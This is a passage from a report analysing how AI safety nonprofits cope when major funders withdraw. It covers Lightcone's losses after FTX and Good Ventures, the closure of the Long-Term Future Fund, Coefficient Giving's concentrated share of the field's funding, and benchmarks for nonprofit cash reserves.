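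Organizations with large reserves may fear that donors will decide their money is needed more elsewhere. That conclusion would be sensible for many donors, but none of these organizations cites this fear as a reason for withholding a figure. When MIRI announced its large gifts of 2026, it said the bigger reserve would let it hire with more confidence. Shrimp Welfare Project, an animal charity that took part in Marginal Funding Week, wrote that it had no funding gap and then described projects that could use another $5 million to $10 million. Both had reasons to be open about their finances, since MIRI was thanking its donors and Shrimp Welfare Project wanted funding for larger plans. An organization with a large reserve and no new plans would find such openness more awkward.

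## What happened when funders withdrew

Several large funders have stopped supporting AI safety nonprofits since 2022. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and the Berkeley conference campus Lighthaven, lost two of its three largest funders within about two years. It has published one of the most detailed accounts of such a loss. Records for other organizations often omit how much money the organization held when a funder left, and sometimes whether it survived.

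### FTX and Lightcone Infrastructure

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, stopped making grants. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, named the Future Fund as one of its three big funders, along with Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). He very roughly estimated that each provided a third of Lightcone's support in 2022. His figures for the later settlement imply that the Future Fund had given Lightcone about $3.4 million in total.

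FTX gave no useful notice, since its payments continued until the month before it failed. According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on ‘right-wing’ conference venue*, a news report on the court filings, a series of 14 transfers totaling $2.9 million went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that was then Lightcone's parent organization, and ended that October. FTX also approved a $1.5 million grant to Lightcone in October. Together, these amounts exceed the $3.4 million that Lightcone seems to have received, so some of the October grant may never have arrived, or the figures may cover different payments. The amount that the Future Fund had promised to AI safety groups but not paid is unknown.

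Lightcone's reserve at the time is also unknown, but the organization had taken on large fixed costs. It had bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into Lighthaven. It owed $1 million a year in interest, which was still due after FTX collapsed. Habryka wrote that FTX never gave Lightcone money directly for the campus but had encouraged it to expand aggressively.

Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, mostly during 2023. Some of the drop was probably because the building work ended. The core team had seven people in late 2024, after years of hiring about one person a year, so Lightcone seems to have kept most of its long-term staff.

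Individual donors provided the first replacement money within about a year. Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, who both made fortunes in cryptocurrency, gave $1 million each in 2023, and two other donors gave $150,000 between them. These gifts helped Lightcone survive the year, but it then faced a lawsuit over the money FTX had already paid.

### Demands for repayment

A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments the company made before it failed, in order to repay its creditors. FTX's estate sought about $5 million from CFAR and Lightcone, including a $1 million deposit on the hotel, which the estate described as an unpaid loan. Habryka replied that no FTX money had gone into buying Lighthaven. The estate also alleged that CFAR had ignored its requests for months in 2023.

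Both organizations were summoned in a court filing in May 2024, 18 months after FTX collapsed, and had settled by that November. Lightcone's side paid $1.7 million, around half of what it had received, and spent another 15 percent, or about $500,000, on legal fees. That left about 35 percent of the original grants for Lightcone's work.

A demand like this does more damage than a lost renewal because it takes money out of the reserve, while a lost renewal only reduces future income. Suppose an organization has $3 million in unrestricted cash and spends $250,000 a month. Half of its income comes from one funder, which has given it $2 million over the years, all of it already spent. Its other donors continue to give $125,000 a month.

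| | Reserve left | Months until it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| The funder does not renew | $3.0 million | 24 |
| The funder goes bankrupt and its estate recovers half the past grants | $1.7 million | 14 |
| The estate recovers all the past grants | $0.7 million | 6 |

The last two rows include legal fees at 15 percent of the past grants, as in Lightcone's case. Future income is the same in all three rows. The organization could survive two years after an ordinary withdrawal, but only six months if it had to repay everything.

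The organization also has to plan for months or years without knowing what it will owe. A cautious director would treat the full claim as a debt and subtract it from the reserve, which might leave almost nothing to spend. New donors may hesitate because their gifts could end up paying the failed company's creditors. Lightcone had been considering starting a research institute, but Habryka wrote that the lawsuit made it a particularly bad home for one.

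Jaan Tallinn and Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs SFF's grant process, paid the $1.7 million settlement. They treated $1.29 million of it as an advance on future grants, and the other $410,000 was in effect a gift. To recover the advance, Tallinn would pay only half of what SFF recommended for Lightcone until those recommendations totaled $2.58 million, after which Lightcone would receive its grants in full again.

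This arrangement protected Lightcone's cash when it had almost none, but reduced its income for years. In late 2025, more than three years after FTX failed, SFF was prepared to match donations to Lightcone at 25 percent, but the deduction for the settlement was still cutting that rate to 12.5 percent. Lightcone expected the deduction to be nearly finished if it raised the full amount it was seeking that winter.

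Other grantees repaid a larger share. The notice *BERI returns all FTX funds* reports that the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) gave back everything it had received from FTX, and warns other recipients that they might face claims. The amount BERI returned, its reserve at the time and any cuts it made are unknown. It spent $7.57 million in 2024, so it evidently found other funding.

Fear of lawsuits is one reason the public record is thin. The philosopher William MacAskill, who had advised the Future Fund, wrote *Personal reflections on FTX* after Effective Ventures, a charity he had helped to run, had completed its own settlement. He still worried that careless remarks could lead to lawsuits against people and organizations, and that even a baseless suit could be very expensive. Organizations that settled quietly also have little reason to publish what they paid.

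### Good Ventures and Lightcone's appeals to the public

Good Ventures decided in 2024 to stop funding several areas that Open Philanthropy had supported. One was the rationality community, a network of people interested in clear thinking, many of whom meet through LessWrong and at Lighthaven. According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy could no longer use Good Ventures' money for any group that did more than a tiny amount of work in this area, even if the case for its other work was strong. He said the exact limits were unclear.

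Lightcone seems to have lost this money because Good Ventures left the area, not because grantmakers were disappointed in its work. In a comment on the 2024 appeal, Eli Rose, who had worked on several of Open Philanthropy's grants to Lightcone, wrote that LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. He said Good Ventures left before Open Philanthropy had decided whether to continue its support, and he was unsure what Open Philanthropy would have decided.

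Habryka roughly estimates that this loss was another third of Lightcone's 2022 support. The FTX settlement took half of SFF's third, leaving one-sixth of the original support. These fractions are simplified, because the three funders did not give equal amounts every year, but they show how losses can combine. It is not clear how much notice Good Ventures gave Lightcone.

In November 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank and expected to spend $3 million over the next 12 months. At that rate its cash would last about 24 days. It also owned a building worth about $1 million next to Lighthaven, but was struggling to borrow against the building because banks found Lightcone's legal structure unusual.

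Lightcone could not save much by cutting staff. Two of the three million dollars were interest payments, because its lender had let it postpone the $1 million due that November until March. Habryka estimated that Lightcone could cut its spending by at most 20 percent, even if it dismissed its specialist software engineers and a third of its core staff. With cuts on that scale, $200,000 would have lasted 30 days instead of 24. Missing the interest payments would have brought Lightcone close to bankruptcy.

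Lightcone therefore asked its users for money, first in November 2024 and again a year later.

| | 2024 appeal | 2025 appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the time | About 24 days of spending | Less than a month of spending |
| Cost of the next year | $3 million | About $2 million |
| Least it needed to survive | $3 million | $1.4 million |
| Amount raised | Just over $2 million | At least $1.46 million |

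The first appeal raised about two-thirds of its goal. Lightcone made the postponed interest payment only because SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports community projects, gave it more money in mid-2025. Over the whole year it received about $3.1 million in donations, almost exactly what it needed beyond its own earnings. Not all of this came from individuals, and Lightcone had planned to count donations from any source toward the appeal's total.

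How much the second appeal raised is less certain. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a page on a donation website, showed $1,457,155 raised by June 2026. That was just above the level at which Lightcone had said it would shut down and start selling Lighthaven. SFF's matching money could have added about $180,000, and donors may have given more through other channels. Lightcone was still operating in July 2026, when it launched Lightcone Commons.

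Donations replaced enough income to keep Lightcone open but did not rebuild its reserve. A year after the first appeal, it was again within a month of running out of money. Lightcone's two totals are close to the $1.80 million that donors gave directly to MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, so a well-known AI safety group may be able to raise about $2 million a year this way. But Lightcone and MIRI were appealing to many of the same people at the same time, so it seems unlikely that ten such groups could each raise as much.

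### Fees as a replacement for grants

Lightcone also replaced some of the lost money by renting out Lighthaven.

| $ million | 2024 | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from Lighthaven | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Costs, including interest | 2.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| Shortfall | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

The 2025 results are Lightcone's estimates from near the end of the year and exclude the interest postponed from 2024. Revenue was much higher than Lightcone had forecast, but costs rose even more, so the campus still needed about $400,000 in donations. That was half the previous year's shortfall, a good result for a venue that Lightcone never designed to break even.

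Fee income can be as concentrated as grants. MATS, the mentoring program, provided about $1.2 million of Lighthaven's 2025 revenue, or more than a third. It was planning to move its summer program to its own space. Lightcone expected to earn more per day from other customers eventually, but not to replace all the bookings in 2026. MATS also receives money from Coefficient Giving, so some of Good Ventures' money may have kept reaching Lightcone as rent after the grants stopped.

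Lightcone Commons may provide more fees. Manifund reports that the platform charges donors 3 percent on top of their grants, and a further 2 percent for its evaluators. On a first round of $45 million, 3 percent would be about $1.35 million, nearly as much as Lightcone needed to survive in 2026. The true figure will be lower because large donors pay a reduced rate, and some of the income will go toward running the platform.

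Conflicts of interest made it harder for Lightcone to find another institutional funder. About half of SFF's evaluators have typically had to stay out of decisions about Lightcone because they are friends with its staff. Lightcone never applied to the Long-Term Future Fund because Habryka helped manage it. In a field where the same people run organizations and assess grants, a nonprofit that loses a funder may have fewer possible replacements than the number of funders suggests.

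### The decline of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, mostly for AI safety, from 2017 to 2026. It belonged to EA Funds, part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and itself depended on donations.

| | Given | Number of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Each year through 2024 | $5 million to $6 million | 100 to 200 |
| 2025 | $1.2 million | 20 |
| 2026, to the middle of the year | $0.7 million | 13 |

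These figures come from the fund's public database, where some grants appear late. EA Funds' own chart of payments shows $1.5 million for 2026. Even so, the fund's giving fell by almost 80 percent between 2024 and 2025.

The decline came at a bad time for groups that had lost funding from Good Ventures. In late 2024 an LTFF manager argued that the fund, if well funded, could support some of the work Good Ventures had stopped supporting. The manager estimated that $1 million would pay for about ten people for a year, and thought this was arguably too little for everything the fund was trying to do. In 2025 the fund gave only slightly more than $1 million.

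A lack of donations does not fully explain the decline. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which announced the closure in August 2026, gives three main reasons. The part-time managers considered their other work more valuable. They had come to doubt that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep knowledge of the field. Some of the grants they liked most, such as those to individuals, companies and policy projects, created legal work and risk for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The fund still had about $3.7 million, enough for three years at its 2025 rate of giving.

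That balance is hard to reconcile with Apart Research's claim that the fund was short of money when it turned Apart down in 2025. New donations may have arrived later, or the managers may have lacked the time to spend what they had. In either case, an applicant can't use a fund's balance or past grants alone to tell how much it is likely to give.

The fund's exit was orderly for applicants. It set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and similar projects, most of it through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and automatically transferred applications if the applicants had agreed to share them. The other $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a full-time team that will make early grants quickly and accept that some projects will fail. By 1 November, nearly three months after its launch, the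 new fund had not published any grants.

Small donors also have to find a new way to give. EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* confirms that the old fund no longer takes donations. Giving What We Can, a charity that recommends funds to donors, explains in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* that it cannot apply its evaluation of the old fund to the new one because the team and scope are different. Longview is also closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Some donors who relied on these recommendations may give elsewhere or wait.

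### Apart Research's 2025 appeal

Apart Research, which runs research competitions and helps new researchers publish their work, made an urgent public appeal for funding in 2025 after the LTFF rejected its application. Its general funding came mostly from Open Philanthropy, the LTFF and SFF, but the share it had expected from the LTFF is unknown.

Apart had exceeded the goals of its previous LTFF grant and was confident of another, so the rejection surprised it. Apart wrote that the person assessing its application had rated it second among all those they handled, and that the LTFF rejected it because the fund could not afford a grant that large. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped. This is Apart's own account, and the funders may have had doubts it did not mention. But the LTFF's budget was shrinking, so it is plausible that the fund could not afford the grant. The $954,800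 Apart sought equals about 80 percent of everything the LTFF gave in 2025.

Late answers from funders gave Apart less time to react. Apart described slow decisions as fairly normal in the field, and there is some evidence for this. Schmidt Sciences was due to decide on two calls for AI safety proposals in the summer of 2026, but had announced no recipients by 1 November. An organization that applies six months before its money runs out and is rejected five months later has one month to find other funding.

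Apart also blamed its own planning. It had based its growth on how much its funding rose from 2022 to 2024, and in hindsight thought it might have done better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. Its budget had grown by no more than 50 percent in a year, which is modest for a young organization but can still shorten runway a lot.

| | Yearly spending | Yearly shortfall | Months until the reserve runs out |
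|---|---|---|---|
| It did not grow | $1.0 million | $0.33 million | 18 |
| It grew by half | $1.5 million | $0.83 million | 7 |

The size of Apart's reserve at the time of the appeal is unknown, as are any cuts it made. Apart had money for particular research projects, which it said was fairly easy to get, but it could not use that money for its wider work of training and supporting new researchers.

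Apart estimated that better publicity would take about six months to produce results, and that winning over major donors from outside AI safety would take two years. Both would probably take too long for an organization with only a few months of reserves. Apart thanked people for many donations during the campaign, but it is unclear how much it raised in total or whether a larger funder replaced the missing grant.

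### Promises that funders dropped

Funding can fall through before anyone receives it. McCaleb's foundation, the Navigation Fund, announced that it was giving $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund reports that this seems never to have happened and that the foundation's website no longer makes the claim. No organization had a right to the money, so none had to report a loss, but any that hired staff in the hope of a grant would have faced a shortfall.

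A promise to a named recipient is stronger, but the funder can still withdraw it. On 3 October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation it had announced three days earlier, because of public statements by the researcher due to receive the money. The withdrawal did not affect a smaller advance grant he had already received. Although the case involved an individual rather than an organization, it supports leaving unpaid grants out of the reserve.

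Other funders gradually run out of money. The AI Safety Fund, one of FAR.AI's five principal supporters, began in 2023 with more than $10 million and distributed most of it in 2024 and 2025. By 1 November 2026, it had announced no new recipients that year and said it would spend the rest on narrowly defined research. FAR.AI may therefore have one fewer major funder than its 2026 announcement suggests.

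### Organizations that closed

Arkose is the clearest case of a nonprofit closing for lack of money. It closed after its 2025 appeal for $200,000. The share of income it lost is unknown.

The Center for AI Policy appears to be a second case. It seems to have closed in 2025, after its director's 30-day warning. It had few possible replacement funders because many charitable funders cannot or will not support lobbying.

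Other closures had different or unknown causes. The Meridian Institute, which managed the AI Safety Fund's grants, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum then took over managing them. Manifund gives no reason for Meridian's closure, so the closure should not count as evidence about lost funding.

The Future of Humanity Institute, a center at Oxford University rather than an independent nonprofit, closed after the university, according to Habryka, froze its hiring and banned it from fundraising. Willing donors might therefore have been unable to help.

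### Comparing the cases

The table covers the four cases with the most information.

| | Lightcone after FTX | Lightcone after Good Ventures | Apart Research after the LTFF | Arkose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income lost | Roughly a third | Roughly a third | Unknown | Unknown |
| Notice | None | Unknown | None before the rejection | Unknown |
| Reserve | Unknown | 24 days in November 2024 | Unknown | Weeks |
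| Cuts | Spending fell from $8 million to $3 million a year, partly because building work ended | No large cuts reported | Unknown | Closed |
| Replacement | Tallinn, Buterin, McCaleb and others | Small donors, fees, SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund | Many small donations, total unknown | Not enough |
| Time to replace | Up to a year for the first gifts, two years to settle the claim | About eight months to cover the first year | Unknown | Never |

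Eight months passed between Lightcone's November 2024 appeal and the grants it received in mid-2025, and the delay is longer if counted from Good Ventures' decision. During those eight months, Lightcone depended on a lender willing to wait for $1 million. Few AI safety groups have a mortgage, so most would have to ask their landlord or staff to wait instead.

A reserve of a few weeks was too small in every case where the figure is known. These cases are less useful for judging how large a reserve is enough, because none of the organizations is known to have held six or twelve months of spending when its funder left. An organization with a year of reserves might have replaced the money without a public appeal, and outsiders would probably never have heard about the loss.

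Organizations that close quietly are missing too. Once the staff have left, nobody may have time or reason to explain what went wrong, and the website may disappear. Apart wrote that other AI safety groups had faced similar funding gaps throughout 2023, 2024 and 2025, but it did not name them. If 20 organizations lost their main funder and 10 closed, but only eight survivors and two of the closed groups left a public account, the survival rate would appear to be 80 percent instead of 50.

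Lightcone survived, but it also had unusual advantages. It could ask for money on the front page of LessWrong, where many of its potential donors spent time, and offer to name parts of its campus after larger donors. It had a venue to rent out and a wealthy supporter prepared to advance $1.7 million. Even so, a year after its first appeal, it had less than a month of cash.

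## What the largest funder has promised and what could make it leave

Coefficient Giving has promised several AI safety nonprofits two or three years of funding, but it does not appear to have promised any level of funding for the field as a whole after 2026. It has made that kind of promise in global health, jointly with Good Ventures, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid 2026). On AI and biosecurity, Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 only that it aimed to keep increasing its grants as long as it found opportunities worth backing. An AI safety nonprofit can therefore rely on little beyond its own grant agreement, if it has one.

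### Limits on one funder's share

In October 2025 Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it and Good Ventures provided a "concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and asked for other donors partly so that they could correct its mistakes. As an example, it said it had been slow to recognize that better AI models were making technical safety research more worthwhile, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some of that research.

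Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees limit the share of their income that can come from one source. These limits work like matching grants, and they also work in reverse. If an organization accepts no more than 50 percent of its income from Coefficient Giving, which is willing to give up to that limit, then each dollar it loses when another donor leaves also reduces what it can accept from Coefficient Giving by a dollar.

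| $ million a year | Before | After a $1 million donor leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Other donors | 2 | 1 |
| Most it can accept from Coefficient Giving | 2 | 1 |
| Total income | 4 | 2 |

The donor who left gave a quarter of the organization's income, but the organization has lost half its income, as much as it would have lost if Coefficient Giving had left instead.

A stricter limit weakens this effect. Each dollar lost elsewhere reduces what the organization can accept from Coefficient Giving by 67 cents at a 40 percent limit, and by 33 cents at 25 percent. The effect disappears if Coefficient Giving was giving well below the limit. Under a 50 percent limit, an organization with $2 million from others and $1 million from Coefficient Giving could lose $1 million elsewhere and still keep the whole grant.

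The organization could also suspend its limit in an emergency, since it chose the limit itself. It would have less freedom under a formal one-to-one match, because the funder sets the terms. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered such matches to encourage grantees to find more donors.

### Multi-year grants and growth

Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that more than half of the grants above $20 million it had ever made for global catastrophic risks were made that year. The table lists five large grants to AI safety nonprofits from 2025 and 2026.

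| Recipient | Grant, $ million | Period | Average per year, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 160 | Unstated | Unknown |
| Redwood Research | More than 70 | 2 years | More than 35 |
| Epoch AI | 68 | 3 years | 22.7 |
| FAR.AI | 28.7 | 3 years | 9.6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 25.6 | 3 years | 8.5 |

Stan gives Redwood's grant as $36 million, which may be one year's share of the larger figure.

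Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution was about a month old when it announced its $160 million grant in July 2026, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million, almost a third of the total, that depends on its hiring and computing needs. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mix of sources once its research has shown some success.

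Most of the more than $30 million that FAR.AI announced for 2025 probably came from Coefficient Giving. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces the text of a $28,675,000 grant that Coefficient Giving made in September of that year. If FAR.AI's total included the whole grant, the grant would make up about 95 percent of a total just above $30 million, or 82 percent of a total of $35 million. Coefficient Giving also gave FAR.AI money that April, which would raise its share further.

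A long grant makes an organization safer while it lasts, because the organization knows roughly how much it will receive and can spend less time raising money. But the organization can be more exposed when the grant ends. Suppose a nonprofit spends $3 million a year, gets half of that from one large funder, and has $1.5 million in reserve. The funder then offers $18 million over three years, and the nonprofit uses it to grow.

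| $ million | Before the grant | At the end of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| From the large funder | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| From other donors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Large funder's share | 50% | 80% |
| Reserve | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| **Months the reserve would last if the funder left** | **12** | **3** |

The nonprofit had three secure years, but if the funder left now, its reserve would last only a quarter as long as before. If it had saved 10 percent of the grant each year instead of spending it, it would have a reserve of $3.3 million, enough to last a little over seven months.

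Redwood could face this problem on a larger scale. If it spent $35 million a year, its reserve at the end of 2024 would last two months instead of 25. Its reserve may have grown since then, and it may not spend the grant evenly.

Coefficient Giving encourages this growth. It often asks its strongest grantees how they could achieve more by spending more, including on computing power and higher salaries. It argues that organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. This argument seems right for an organization that can find new funders later. But higher salaries are riskier than computing costs, because a nonprofit can cut computing much faster.

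BlueDot Impact has grown especially fast. Its chief executive wrote in October 2026 that it had grown from 6 to 20 people in six months and would reach about 50 over the next year, according to Manifund. It is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. Its three-year grant from Coefficient Giving makes up 36 percent of the $71 million it had raised by September. Coefficient Giving's overall share is higher, because it has made BlueDot at least three other grants.

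### Payment, renewal and final grants

Coefficient Giving does not appear to publish general rules on how it pays large grants, whether grantees may save part of them, or what it gives organizations it stops funding. Individual grants give some idea of its practice.

Epoch seems to receive its three-year grant in yearly instalments. If so, most of the money is still unpaid and does not belong in its reserve. Under Resolution's conditions, a slow start to hiring could reduce its later income.

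Smaller groups tend to get shorter grants. *Request for Proposals*, a listing for a Coefficient Giving call on AI governance that closed in January 2026, lists typical grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. For its open calls on training and events, Coefficient Giving aims to decide within three months. At that pace, a group with a one-year grant would have to apply well before the ninth month to have time to approach other funders if rejected.

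Renewals can come early. Open Philanthropy's *BlueDot Impact General Support 2024* (2024) records a grant of about $5 million over two years. The next grant came in 2025, apparently before the earlier one had run out, and was more than three times as large per year. Renewals can also be smaller than the previous grant, as when Epoch AI's main grant fell from $6.9 million in 2023 to $4.1 million in 2024, although the two may have covered different periods.

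Decisions on new grants can take much less than three months. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation, and it approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman in 12 days. Coefficient Giving badly wanted to support both projects, so an ordinary grantee with six weeks of cash should not expect the same speed.

There is less evidence about how Coefficient Giving ends its support. In September 2026, it stopped running its program for people moving into AI safety careers, transferred it to BlueDot with a grant to support it, and directed applicants to BlueDot. This was an orderly exit, but the program was Coefficient Giving's own, and a nonprofit that loses its grant may get different treatment.

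A group that loses Good Ventures' funding but keeps the confidence of Coefficient Giving's staff may get help finding other donors. Coefficient Giving was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in October 2025. It claimed that its suggestions to outside donors were typically two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable AI safety grants Good Ventures was still making, although it was recruiting donors at the time. If its staff lose confidence in a group, these donors will probably hear about that too.

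### Why Coefficient Giving might leave

The cause of a withdrawal affects how many organizations lose money at once and how easily they can replace it. The entries below are judgments based on the cases and statements in this section and the previous one.

| Cause | Who would probably lose money | Likely warning | Chance of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of priorities | Groups in one area of work | Perhaps months | Fair, if other funders still value the area |
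| Reputational or political pressure | One group, or groups doing similar political work | Little or none | Poor, if other funders have the same worry |
| Fall in the donors' wealth | Most grantees | Visible in share prices, but sudden | Poor, if other donors lose money too |
| End of a planned spending period | Most grantees | Potentially years | Depends on whether new donors have arrived |

Coefficient Giving's priorities could change even while its total budget grows. The head of its AI work now thinks that transformative AI, meaning AI that profoundly changes society, may arrive within a few years, and one of its teams works on what to do if that happens. A group whose research would take ten years to become useful could lose support to one that can help immediately. Coefficient Giving organizes its other AI teams by subject, which reduces this risk somewhat, and it thinks most of its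 work would still be worthwhile if transformative AI took longer to arrive.

Individual grantmakers' judgment also matters more than it used to. To save time, Coefficient Giving now requires only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated a typical grant to actively approve it. That helps applicants, but a grantee could lose its main advocate if one employee leaves. The grantee could not easily appeal to the donors directly, because Good Ventures has no staff of its own, according to *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a Stanford PACS interview with Cari Tuna.

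Dustin Moskovitz invested in the AI company Anthropic in 2021. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit vehicle, partly to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest", as Tuna told Forbes India. The move changed their investments and not their grants, but donors who care about how their holdings look may also care about how their grantees look.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has become more cautious too. In 2026 the company that runs its grant process asked nine outside organizations, including FAR.AI, for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. A nonprofit whose work is controversial may now have to satisfy its peers as well as the evaluators.

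A planned end to spending is harder to assess, because Tuna and Moskovitz do not appear to have published a final date. They have said they want to give away the vast majority of their fortune as quickly as they can. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at about $11 billion in late 2025 and Good Ventures' assets at about $10 billion, with more in donor-advised funds. Coefficient Giving has committed $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026 to 2028. If it also spends $1 billion a year on AI, the total over those three years will be $7.5 billion, more than a third of the combined $21 billion. Investment gains could replace much of this, and the couple have found it difficult to give money away faster than their fortune grows.

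Coefficient Giving is spending quickly partly because it expects other donors to arrive and wants AI safety organizations to be large enough to use those donors' money well. If the donors come late or prefer other causes, organizations that grew to prepare for them could have a main funder with less left to give.

Coefficient Giving's plans can also change a lot within a year. It first allocated $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, then raised this to $1 billion in July. It warned that the increase might be a one-off surge, according to *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* (2026), a commentary on the EA Forum. Four months later it promised still more. These changes were all increases, but a nonprofit's three-year budget based on any one of the figures would have been badly wrong.

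### Which donors could lose money together

Having several funders protects an organization less if the same event would make them all poorer. Suppose an organization has four equal funders, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of stopping its support in a given year. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance of losing all four in one year is 1 in 10,000. If all four stop whenever AI companies' share prices collapse, the chance is 1 in 10. The real figure for most AI safety nonprofits must be somewhere in between.

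| Source of money | Where the wealth comes from | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, through Coefficient Giving | Facebook and later investments | A fall in technology shares |
| SFF | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic, and Moskovitz | A fall in technology shares or in Anthropic's value |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | A fall in OpenAI's value |
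| Anthropic employees and investors | Anthropic shares | A fall in Anthropic's value, or a delay to its stock market listing |
| Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb | Cryptocurrency | A fall in cryptocurrency prices |

A collapse in the value of AI companies would therefore affect at least the first four rows, with the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's shareholders affected most directly. The damage to Good Ventures is harder to predict without knowing what it and Moskovitz own now. Money already in the foundation has to go to charity, so Moskovitz could not take it back if he lost his personal fortune, but it could still lose value. If Good Ventures' $10 billion halved, it would not cover both the $3.5 billion promised to GiveWell's recommendations for 2027 and 2028 and two more years of AI grants at $1 billion a year. The couple would then have to add money or cut something. AI safety grants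 would be at risk because the money for GiveWell's recommendations in those years is already publicly promised.

Cryptocurrency has already caused losses of this kind. FTX collapsed in 2022, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute both lost money on their investments that year. An organization could have lost a funder and part of its reserve at once, though cryptocurrency and AI shares may not always fall together.

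New money from AI companies would probably make the field more exposed to their share prices. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned listings. For AI safety and governance alone, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to give away or invest in companies tens of billions of dollars within several years. Both estimates come from senior people at Coefficient Giving, who know many of these donors but cannot control when they give. Resolution also expects that it may benefit from Anthropic's listing. If a listing is delayed by a year, an organization that hired in expectation of this money would have a funding gap even if share prices never fell.

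By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programs and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures that Manifund cites. A recipient still awaiting payment would depend on the foundation's ability to turn its stake in OpenAI into cash.

Some organizations, such as the Astralis Foundation, avoid part of this risk by taking no money from major AI companies or their employees. Astralis also says that no single donor dominates its funding. Its grantees may have steadier support if AI shares fall, although its donors could own those shares too. But Astralis will miss much of the new wealth if the listings succeed.

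General foundations may be a better hedge, but they give far less to this work. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) plans to give $100 million through 2031 for work on AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. That averages about $20 million a year across three technologies, compared with more than $35 million a year from Coefficient Giving for Redwood alone.

### Investments in AI companies

Epoch holds part of its own money in semiconductor and AI stocks. It reasons that the shares should rise if AI advances quickly, which is when the public would most need better information about AI. If AI turns out to matter less, Epoch would have less money but also less important work to do.

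The argument makes more sense for long-term savings than for an operating reserve. Suppose an organization spends $500,000 a month and has a $6 million reserve, a third of it in AI shares.

| | Reserve, $ million | Months covered |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares double | 8.0 | 16 |
| No change | 6.0 | 12 |
| AI shares fall by 60 percent | 4.8 | 9.6 |

The organization would gain the extra four months when donors with AI wealth were richer and more likely to give, and take the loss when those donors were poorer and it most needed its reserve. AI shares could also crash while the technology kept improving, for example if competition pushed down profits. Epoch would then have less money for work that was as important as ever. An organization could avoid most of this problem by keeping a year of spending in cash and investing only the rest. Epoch does not state how much it holds in AI shares, so its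 exposure could be small.

Coefficient Giving, by contrast, said on 22 October 2026 that by default neither it nor Good Ventures would keep a stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies it invests in, according to a summary by Manifund. It will give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, so that its AI policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in those companies. It expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, but grants will remain its main form of support.

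The policy should make it harder for critics to claim that Coefficient Giving funds AI policy groups for profit. It does little to protect AI safety nonprofits from a fall in share prices, because the couple's existing fortune is many times larger than the planned investments. It also keeps these nonprofits from sharing in the gains if the companies succeed. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) warns the charity's other donors that the gift "will not produce cash for some time".

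## What research on other nonprofits says about reserves and reliance on one donor

Nonprofits in other fields are often told to keep three to six months of spending in reserve. The origin of that range is unclear, and none of the studies described below tests whether reserves of that size are enough. Far more research examines where nonprofits get their income. Most of it compares types of income, such as donations and fees, rather than individual donors, so its results apply only partly to an organization that depends on one funder.

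### How much cash US nonprofits hold

The typical nonprofit in Nonprofit Finance Fund's *2025 State of the Nonprofit Sector Survey* had about three months of cash. The survey ran from 30 January to 14 March 2025 and collected 2,206 usable responses from US nonprofit leaders, 1,862 of whom answered the question about cash.

| Months of cash | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 8% |
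| 2 | 14% |
| 3 | 20% |
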